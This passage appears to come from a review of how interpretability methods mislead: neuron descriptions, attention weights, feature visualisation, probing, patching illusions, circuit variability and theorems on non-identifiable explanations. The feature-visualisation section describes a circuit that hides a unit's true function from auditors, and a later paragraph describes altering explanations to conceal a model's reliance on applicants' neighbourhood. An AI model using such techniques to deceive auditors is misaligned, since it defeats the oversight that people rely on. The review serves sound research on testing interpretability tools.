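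Their other tests were more demanding. When they ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from its description, they reversed 73% of the damage that could be undone. They also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions that captured only the theme of one dataset would be unlikely to make this possible. The study also includes random directions as baselines, and the descriptions support a claim about neurons in particular only to the extent that neurons do better than those baselines.

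The design of Goodfire's model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a possible confound. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. If the router sorts tokens by type, neurons inside an expert will look selective because they receive only a narrow range of text. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai tested this in two other mixture-of-experts models by grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so the sorting accounted for much of their apparent selectivity. Routing in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends much less on the token's identity, so the same explanation may not hold there.

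In the post, inneratom-ai also questions how far results from one model apply to others. Tigges and colleagues had found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 models needed to stay within that limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, explaining a single prediction could involve listing a very large number of neurons.

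In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap examine what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" when the prompt is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The examples that activate this neuron most strongly could look unrelated even though its contribution is the same, and an automated description of those examples does not mention "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

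That figure describes contributions to a single prediction. It does not mean that only 1% of neurons respond to unrelated inputs, so it is compatible with the illusion in BERT. The "John" neuron is another example of how the strongest inputs can be misleading about what a neuron means. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several tests for whether a unit has a single meaning, including coherent inputs, a short description and a single causal role, and that a unit can pass one test and fail another. Much of the disagreement about how many neurons are understandable comes from using different tests.

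Other comparisons give mixed results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAEs do. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons in the image network AlexNet were worse for explanation than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata could answer that AlexNet is an old design, since the essay attributes much of the improvement to newer architectures. In Cammarata's experiments, architectural changes raised the share of interpretable neurons in the last layer of an early image network from almost zero to 99–100%.

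The choice of test text still matters even if most neurons pass. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that a main purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron that represents one thing in ordinary web text might represent another in the rare prompts that lead to such behaviour. Tigges and colleagues themselves found a neuron for Colorado that occasionally represents tornadoes instead.

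### Attention weights

Attention weights seem to offer a simpler explanation because the network computes them itself. An attention layer gives each token a weight αᵢ between 0 and 1, with the weights summing to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of the tokens' vectors, Σ αᵢhᵢ. If "waste" has most of the weight in a film review, it seems natural to say that "waste" decided the network's verdict.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on networks that read a text with an LSTM and then apply one attention layer. They kept each trained network fixed and searched, for each text, for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but left the output almost unchanged, and they often succeeded. In one hostile review, moving the weight from "waste" to words such as "was" gave practically the same prediction. The original weights also correlated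 only weakly with gradient-based measures of importance.

This is partly because an LSTM's vector for one word also contains information about the surrounding words. If two tokens have the same vector h, moving weight between them cannot change the sum, because αh + βh = (α + β)h. In a clearly negative review, many of the vectors may encode nearly the same sentiment.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that these alternative weights did not come from any trained model. The network computes its weights together with everything else, while Jain and Wallace could choose new ones separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also rejected the idea that an explanation must be the only possible one. If two sets of weights lead to the same answer, either might still describe how a particular network reached it.

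Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed stricter tests. One gives every token equal weight. On some of the datasets this worked about as well as learned attention, so the learned weights there could not have explained much. Another test trains a whole model to make the same predictions as the original with different attention weights. This was possible, but the new weights usually differed less from the original ones than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. The original weights were also generally more useful than the alternatives when transferred to a simpler model that looks at each word separately. This is evidence that trained attention captures something about which words matter for the task, but a large weight on a word still doesn't prove that the word decided the answer.

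### Synthesised images

Feature visualisation creates an image that strongly activates a unit, rather than searching a dataset for one. It starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the unit's activation. If the result is full of dog faces, people assume that the unit also detects dogs in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this assumption fails. They exploited the fact that synthesised images look very different from photographs, so a small added circuit can tell them apart. In simplified form, the altered unit computes

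d(x) · a(x) + (1 − d(x)) · v(x),

where d is 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesised images, a is the unit's original response and v is a response to something else. On photographs, the unit behaves as before and the network keeps its accuracy. The visualisation starts from noise, where d is 0, and therefore produces whatever v prefers. A developer could use such a circuit to hide what a unit does from an auditor.

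Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a circuit designed to deceive this tool, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered network. They compared its activations for synthesised images with its activations for photographs of the same class. In much of the network, the two were no more alike than activations for photographs of different classes. A synthesised image can therefore activate a unit by a different route from the one that photographs use. This makes the image weaker evidence about what the unit normally does, but the image may still be accurate, since two routes can detect the same thing.

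Weak tools can also make a unit look less coherent than it is. Cammarata says this happened with some units in early image networks.

### How often the inferences fail

A single counterexample refutes the claim that an inference always holds, but we can't judge how often the inference fails without knowing how researchers found the counterexample. Ghorbani, Dombrowski, and Jain and Wallace all used optimisation to search for failures. Their success rates measure how often such a search finds a misleading case, which could be far more often than a user would meet one by chance. Kindermans and colleagues' simple shift is more worrying for everyday work, because software often rescales or shifts images for ordinary reasons.

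Bolukbasi and colleagues came closest to measuring a typical rate, because they picked neurons at random. But their figure of 80% comes from 25 sets of sentences, with a 95% confidence interval of about 59% to 93%. They also studied one model and examined its earlier layers only informally. Biderman and colleagues point out that behaviour found in one model may be absent from another trained on slightly different data.

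How often an explanation method fails matters less when someone has a reason to deceive. A bank that wants to hide its credit model's reliance on an applicant's neighbourhood needs only one reliable way to alter the explanations, and an auditor has to assume that the bank may find it. A researcher debugging their own model has no such opponent, and would learn more from testing randomly chosen inputs from everyday use than from another constructed failure.

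## Interventions on the network and the controls they need

Barez and colleagues recount that probing studies catalogued a large amount of information in networks' activations between 2016 and 2019. But Ravichander and colleagues found that networks can keep information they don't need, so researchers also change the activations and watch the output. A change in the output can have several causes, so interventions need controls too.

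### Ablation, patching and interchange on a small example

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks that one of its units holds the sum of the first two. Given (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 6. The researcher ablates the unit by setting its activation to zero, and the output falls to 3. The unit affects the output, but the hypothesis could still be wrong, because the output would also fall to 3 if the unit held only the third number, which is 3.

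Activation patching can distinguish these possibilities. The researcher runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and stores the unit's activation, then runs it on (1, 2, 3) and inserts the stored value. If the unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, the stored value is 9 and the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds the third number, the stored value is 6 and the output becomes 3 + 6 = 9.

An interchange intervention is the same swap, used to test a hypothesis about the whole algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm ("add the first two numbers, then add the third"), makes the swap in both the algorithm and the network, and compares the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps, over many pairs of inputs, that give matching outputs.

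*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes patching in a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The researcher stores one component's activation on this prompt and inserts it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

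Setting an activation to zero may give later layers a value they never normally receive, so many researchers use resample ablation, which replaces the activation with one from another prompt.

### Deleting a property or just deleting directions

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses grammatical information by deleting it. They trained a linear probe to predict a property from BERT's final-layer vectors, then projected out the directions the probe used, so that the vectors no longer varied along them. A new probe could often still predict the property from what remained, so they repeated the process, known as iterative nullspace projection, until a probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and measured how often it predicted the right word.

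Deleting directions can lower accuracy whatever information they contain, so the team also deleted the same number of random directions. In another control, they supplied the correct labels alongside the altered vectors and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, losing the property was enough to explain the drop. The table gives percentages for sentences in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. With intact vectors, BERT predicted about 94% of these words correctly.

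| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy, random directions deleted | Word accuracy, property deleted | Word accuracy, labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
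| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, yet deleting that information did no harm at this layer. The 12 part-of-speech tags give the clearest positive result. Deleting them lowered accuracy by 32 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 4. Some of the recovery in the last column comes from retraining, since supplying the labels alongside intact vectors also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

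Deleting dependency labels lowered accuracy by 87 points, the largest drop for any property, but the random control, which deleted 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, lowered it by 82. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, the procedure called for 820 deletions, more than the vector has dimensions, and accuracy was 4.67% with either kind of deletion. These comparisons barely support their conclusion that dependency labels are important for predicting words.

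### Checking that the property is gone

Many studies delete only the direction that a probe uses. *Refit the Probe* shows why this does not test whether a network needs a property. Suppose a layer stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new probe can read y from the second coordinate.

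Suppose two coordinates both encode y and an intervention deletes the first. If later layers read that coordinate, the network fails at its task even though y is still available. The network's behavior doesn't change if later layers read the second coordinate instead, even if it depends on y. Neither result shows whether the network needs y. The paper tested whether y can still be decoded after such a deletion by removing the probe's direction in 60 small networks and training a new probe on each. In 58 of them, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

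The paper then applied iterative nullspace projection, deleting up to 100 of each layer's 128 dimensions, and compared the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. The tasks included parity (tracking whether the number of ones so far is odd or even) and tracking the order of three shuffled objects. On these two tasks, deleting a single direction had reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, but deleting the larger subspace usually eliminated most of it.

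| Task and network | New probe's accuracy after deletion | Chance | Share of task accuracy above chance lost | Share lost with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 0.859 | 0.500 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Three objects, Mamba-2 | 0.184 | 0.167 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Depth of nested brackets, transformer | 0.314 | 0.091 | 0.932 | 0.586 |

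The Mamba-2 results are convincing because a linear probe could no longer find the property, the network failed, and random deletions did almost no harm. The LSTM result is weaker than it looks because a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy. By the paper's own reasoning, the network's failure therefore does not show that it needed parity. On nested brackets, deleting 100 random directions destroyed more than half of the transformer's performance, so deleting 32 is a fairer comparison. This lowered performance by 0.83 when the directions came from probes and by 0.04 when they were random.

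One Mamba network still solved parity after the accuracy of a linear probe on one of its layers had fallen to chance. Either the network didn't need that layer to represent parity, or the layer still represented parity in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

Remove-and-retrain tests evaluate attribution maps by removing the pixels they rank highest. The researcher covers these pixels in all the training and test images, trains a new network on the altered training images, and measures how far accuracy falls. Retraining ensures that the network is familiar with images altered in this way. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so the new network may do well even when many are missing. The researcher therefore needs to repeat the procedure with randomly ranked pixels to know how large a fall to expect from a useless map.

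The new network can also learn to use pixels that the original ignored. Suppose the original recognises bicycles by the front wheel alone, and a map correctly highlights that wheel. If the researcher covers it, the new network can learn to use the back wheel, and accuracy may hardly fall, so a poor score does not prove that the map was wrong about the original network.

### Networks that compensate for damage

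Even if an ablation removes everything it should, the rest of the network may compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the score of the model's top answer, which they calculated by translating the layer's output into word scores. Their second measure of importance was how far the top answer's score fell when they ablated the layer.

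Ablating a layer should have lowered the top answer's score by at least as much as the layer directly contributes to it, because ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. When middle layers were ablated, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

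McGrath and colleagues illustrate complete self-repair with a small system whose output is

y = x + f(x, u),

where u is the input and x is a component that normally copies it. The backup f is 0 when x = u, and equals u otherwise. If u = 5, the normal output is 5 + 0. With x ablated, it is 0 + 5. The ablation suggests that x does nothing, although x produces the whole output when the system is intact.

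Researchers had suggested that dropout caused self-repair by training networks to cope with missing units, but this model had trained without dropout. Self-repair also complicates the test that Leavitt and Morcos proposed for curve-selective neurons. The neurons may still be important in the intact network even if ablating them hardly lowers accuracy. A large drop is easier to interpret if ablating random neurons causes a smaller one.

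### Patching through a dormant pathway

An intervention can also make a network behave in a new way. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen when researchers patch one direction in a layer's activation instead of the whole activation. Suppose the activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 for the Eiffel Tower prompt and −1 for the Colosseum prompt, but later layers ignore it. The second can affect the answer but is dormant, meaning it is 0 for both prompts. Copying the whole Eiffel Tower activation, (1, 0), into the Colosseum run has no effect because only the ignored coordinate changes.

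Now suppose the researcher patches only along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2. The patched activation is

act_B + (p_A − p_B)v,

where act_B is the Colosseum activation, and p_A and p_B measure how far the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum activations extend along v. Here p_A = 1/√2 and p_B = −1/√2, which gives

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, a value that neither prompt produces, and the answer may change to "Paris". The patch used the difference in a coordinate that later layers ignore to activate one that the model wasn't using, so it only appears to have found where the model stores the city.

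The team looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, which uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model tracks the position of the repeated name, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. The team used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it has a chosen effect. Here, the effect was to make the model more likely to predict the repeated name.

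They trained one direction in the MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total of layer outputs that skip connections carry forward. The table shows the average percentage of the model's preference for the correct name that each patch removed. Values above 100% mean the model preferred the wrong name on average, and negative values mean the patch strengthened the preference for the correct name.

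| Location | Trained direction | Only the part that later computation reads | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the middle column is an approximation based on three attention heads known to use the name's position. In the MLP, a matrix compresses 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so it ignores at least 2,304 dimensions. Most of the trained direction's effect depended on those ignored dimensions, as in the two-coordinate example. The team also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction is not evidence that the MLP learned to track names. The team recommends searching the residual stream and checking the result with other experiments.

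### Whether the effect is an illusion

The developers of DAS objected to calling these results illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, see them as discoveries about how networks represent information. Their main argument uses a three-unit network from the original paper. For an input x, its hidden activations are (x, 0, x), and its output is

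2h₂ + h₃ = x.

Makelov and colleagues treated the third unit as the one that really carries the signal, but patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 also works. If the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5, the hidden activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5.

Wu and colleagues applied the test in the middle column of the table to the third unit. The part of the unit's direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector gave 1.8 instead of 5, so the direction that was supposed to be genuine seemed to fail the test.

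That result depends on the vector's length. The patching formula assumes a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Rescaling it to length 1 gives the full output of 5, but so does rescaling the supposedly illusory direction, so the test cannot distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues also say that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the axes can swap the directions' roles. Still, as the reply argues more generally, a direction that a network really uses can have a part that later layers ignore, so finding such a part is not enough to discredit the direction.

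The two groups also disagree about how to measure success. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the model's preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that a partial shift matters because several components may contribute to the same signal.

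But the two groups' measurements agree closely. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, interchange intervention accuracy was 4% in the MLP and about 70% in the residual stream. Both groups therefore place the information about name position mainly in the residual stream. They disagree about whether the weak effect in the MLP is evidence of unused structure or misleads researchers about how the model works.

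### Locating a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the intuition that a fact should be edited where the model stores it. They used GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and located facts with causal tracing, which damages the input and then restores some of the activations.

In one example, the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city where the Space Needle stands. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name lowered this to 0.001. The method then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the lost probability returns. The layers where this recovers the most probability supposedly hold the fact.

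For 652 facts, Hase and colleagues compared these tracing results with the success of ROME, which edits one layer's MLP weights to make the model state a chosen falsehood. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers, it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

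ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to explain, and the last layer may account for much of the 94.7%. But the team found similar results with other models, editing methods and measures of success. They also tried a task closer to causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite a noisy input. Tracing results were related to success on this task, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

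Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They showed that in GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, ROME's edits at layers 20 to 35 closely resemble an intervention along one direction in the MLP. The intervention almost stopped working when they removed the part of the direction that later computation ignores. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact. This makes a successful edit poor evidence of where the fact was stored, though that is not a problem for someone who only wants to change the answer.

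They also used DAS to find directions that changed one fact into another. Wu and colleagues criticised that experiment because each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Such a direction might just insert the new answer, and nobody had checked whether it worked for other facts. This objection does not apply to the comparison with ROME.

### Circuits compared with random circuits

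Researchers often use patching to find circuits. They keep the connections, or edges, that seem to matter for a task and replace the activations passing along the others. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits against three strict requirements:

- The circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
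- Once the circuit is removed, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Every edge should be necessary.

One test of whether an edge in a circuit is necessary compares the effect of removing it with the effect of removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit. A necessary edge should have a larger effect than most of the random ones. Because many edges were tested, the results were corrected for multiple comparisons.

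Two circuits that researchers had built into networks by hand met all three requirements. None of the four circuits found in trained transformers met the requirement of performing as well as the full model. The circuit for continuing repeated text met the other two requirements, and the one for completing Python documentation met only the last of the three. The circuits for the IOI task and for "Greater-Than", a task of completing a span of years with a later year, met none.

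A circuit passes the first two tests when the data contain no significant evidence against it, so a bad circuit could pass if there is too little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

The team also compared each circuit with 100 random circuits of a given size. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than at least 90% of random circuits, even when the random ones contained 90% of the model's edges. This shows that the published circuits were not arbitrary, but the result is less impressive than it sounds because a random circuit may fail if it lacks a single essential edge. About half the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit could be removed without much effect, so neither circuit was as small as possible.

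Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network. But for IOI and Greater-Than, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing every edge in the model. This happened when activations from a similar prompt replaced the original ones, but not when zeros did, so the damage from removing a circuit depends partly on the replacement values.

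### How much circuits vary

A circuit can beat random circuits and still change when researchers repeat the search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 Small on individual inputs. For a typical edge, the standard deviation across inputs was about half the average effect. When they used edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates effects from gradients, the standard deviation was often larger than the average effect.

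They then drew 100 new datasets from the original one by sampling with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.561 across three tasks and three models. It averaged 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts and 0.790 when they generated new examples of the same task. Two small random circuits would share almost no edges, so the searches found something repeatable. But a single published diagram could easily include edges that another sample would leave out.

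Changing the search settings could matter more. On the Greater-Than task in a version of Llama with a billion parameters, one group of settings gave a circuit with 28 edges. Two changes, to how the search combined scores across inputs and to what replaced the removed activations, gave a circuit with 10. Their Jaccard index was 0.086, which means they shared only three edges:

3 / (28 + 10 − 3) ≈ 0.086.

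Even so, the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs. Their agreement with the model therefore gives little reason to prefer one circuit over the other.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average circuit overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Their measure treats all edges as equally important, so it could miss a stable core surrounded by minor edges that vary between datasets. Larger datasets and more exact patching could reduce some of the variation, but they would not help choose between circuits that fit the evidence equally well. Mathematical proofs show that such circuits can exist.

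## Mathematical limits on finding a single correct explanation

If someone knows only that two numbers add up to 10, measuring the sum more carefully will never reveal the numbers. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when the available evidence singles out one value for it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. A researcher chooses what kinds of explanation to consider, what questions an explanation should answer, and how to measure its errors. The average error of an explanation e is

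L(e) = E_q[D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)],

where q is a question drawn from the chosen set and D measures how far apart the two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest L, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore.

### Two pathways that do the same job

The same paper works through a network small enough to check by hand. Its input X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Y therefore always equals X, and either node alone is enough to produce it.

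There are four possible circuits: the empty one, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. To test a circuit, the researcher sets every node outside it to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same. With B at 0, the output is still A, which equals X, so {A} has no error. {B} has no error for the same reason, and {A, B} has none because no node is set to 0. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong with probability p. Testing more inputs would not help choose between the other three circuits, because they give the same output for every input.

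Choosing the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but leaves both {A} and {B}. Swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged, so these circuits tie under any criterion that doesn't depend on how the nodes are labeled.

Intervening on single nodes shows whether each circuit correctly describes the network. A circuit predicts that changing a node outside it will not affect the output. The table compares the network's output with the output each circuit predicts.

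| | No intervention | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | X | 1 | 1 |
| {A, B} | X | 1 | 1 |
| {A} | X | 1 | X |
| {B} | X | X | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When B is set to 1, the circuit {A} gives the wrong output whenever X is 0, which has probability 1 − p. The circuit {B} fails in the same way when A is set to 1. Only the circuit {A, B} always gives the right output. Setting either node to 1 is an interchange intervention, since each node takes the value 1 when X is 1.

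A preference for small circuits had ruled out the correct one. If Y were a behaviour that someone wanted to remove, and they believed the circuit was {A}, they would disable A, but the behaviour would continue through B.

Asking more questions can only reduce the number of explanations that answer them all correctly. In this example it was obvious which interventions to try, but a large network may have backup pathways that work only for some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish them.

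### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes non-identifiability from three other problems that can make an explanation unreliable.

| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, seed or settings, or lacks a statistical correction | Active voxels in the dead salmon |
| Poor fit | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind predicts the network badly | A linear probe for a property that the network encodes non-linearly |
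| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | The circuits {A} and {B} |
| Mismatch | The researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another | High probe accuracy on tense as evidence that the network uses tense |

One result can have several of these problems at once. The correlations between a random BERT's activations and the sentiment of film reviews involved both estimation error and a mismatch. More data and better statistics reduce estimation error, but they don't remove non-identifiability. The same group's Monte Carlo test doesn't remove it either, because a trained network can beat every random copy and still have several equally good explanations.

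Whether an answer is identifiable also depends on the exact question. For a given set of inputs, the effect of patching one component has a single value, which a researcher can compute. But a large effect does not establish the stronger claim that the component is where the network carries out the task if another component could do the same job.

### Counting the explanations of small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for every explanation of networks small enough to make this feasible. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

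They first ran every possible circuit on its own and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to interpret every unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with the units that fed into it. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for units that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network. Interchange interventions settled the two-pathway example, but they did not single out one algorithm here.

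Another XOR network shows where some of these explanations come from. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one of its circuits. In half of them, one first-layer unit computes "not both inputs", and in the other half it computes "neither input". The unit's activation falls as more inputs are 1, and the two readings of the unit divide its range at different points. They conflict partly because the method allows each unit only two values. A description with three values might cover both.

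The competing algorithms can also be more alike than their number suggests. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fitted this second network perfectly. All four use whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is. Swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 in the intermediate units makes two of them identical. The explanations differ more seriously in location, since either of two units could hold the same intermediate value.

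The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers went from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for searches that started with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for searches that started with algorithms. The circuit figures are underestimates because the search considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had just one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

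Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which had three units each, and found 3,209 working circuits there. Each one, joined to the intact earlier layers, gives a working circuit for the whole network. A network with a more realistic task can therefore also have many circuits, although the part they searched was tiny.

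### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers must locate the algorithm's variables in the network's activations. They use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They make the interchange intervention on one of these coordinates, then convert the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search uses linear maps, but causal abstraction, the underlying theory, allows any reversible function.

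Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test empty. For any network and algorithm that meet five conditions, some map gives perfect interchange intervention accuracy:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite pieces of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
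- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
- The network already solves the task.

The proof works because a layer's activations identify the input. A complex enough map can recognise the input, calculate the algorithm's intermediate value, and store it in one coordinate while the others preserve the remaining information. After the swap, the reverse map supplies activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performed. Pimentel and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about BERT.

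Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the IOI task. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a small reversible neural network as the map, models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy at every size. These models couldn't do the task, so they didn't meet the theorem's last condition. The experiment therefore shows that perfect alignment is possible in a case the theorem doesn't cover.

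The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map aligned the model almost perfectly both before and throughout training. Linear maps came close to perfect alignment only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance.

The perfect scores depended on using the same names to train and test the map. When Sutter and colleagues tested it on new names, accuracy was low. A map that captured how the network tracks the order of any two names should have worked on these too, so testing on new names is a useful control for studies that rely on flexible maps.

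In another experiment, training failed to find a perfect map even though the proof shows that one exists. A small network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors were alike, meaning that the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. Sutter and colleagues tried to align it with an algorithm that copies the first vector before computing the answer. Their map fitted 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million examples it did not exceed 55% even on the training data. It probably lacked the capacity to represent the complicated function that the proof describes.

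### Opposite models with the same attribution score

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a separate theorem about attribution maps, for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

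Suppose a model f has one feature, the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Completeness requires the feature's score to be f(1) − f(0). If f(x) = x, the score is 1, and raising the feature further raises the output. A second model rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls in a straight line through 1 at x = 1. Its score is also 1, but raising the feature further lowers the output. A third model starts at 1, dips to 0.5 halfway and returns to 1. Its score is 0, although its output is rising at x = 1.

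The theorem extends this to any two ways a model might behave when one feature changes within a chosen range. It requires a baseline that includes values outside this range. It also requires a class of models flexible enough to behave in either way within the range and follow suitable straight-line pieces elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do. A test that uses only the attribution scores then satisfies

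specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where specificity is the chance of recognising the first behaviour and sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. Someone who ignored the scores and flipped a coin could do equally well.

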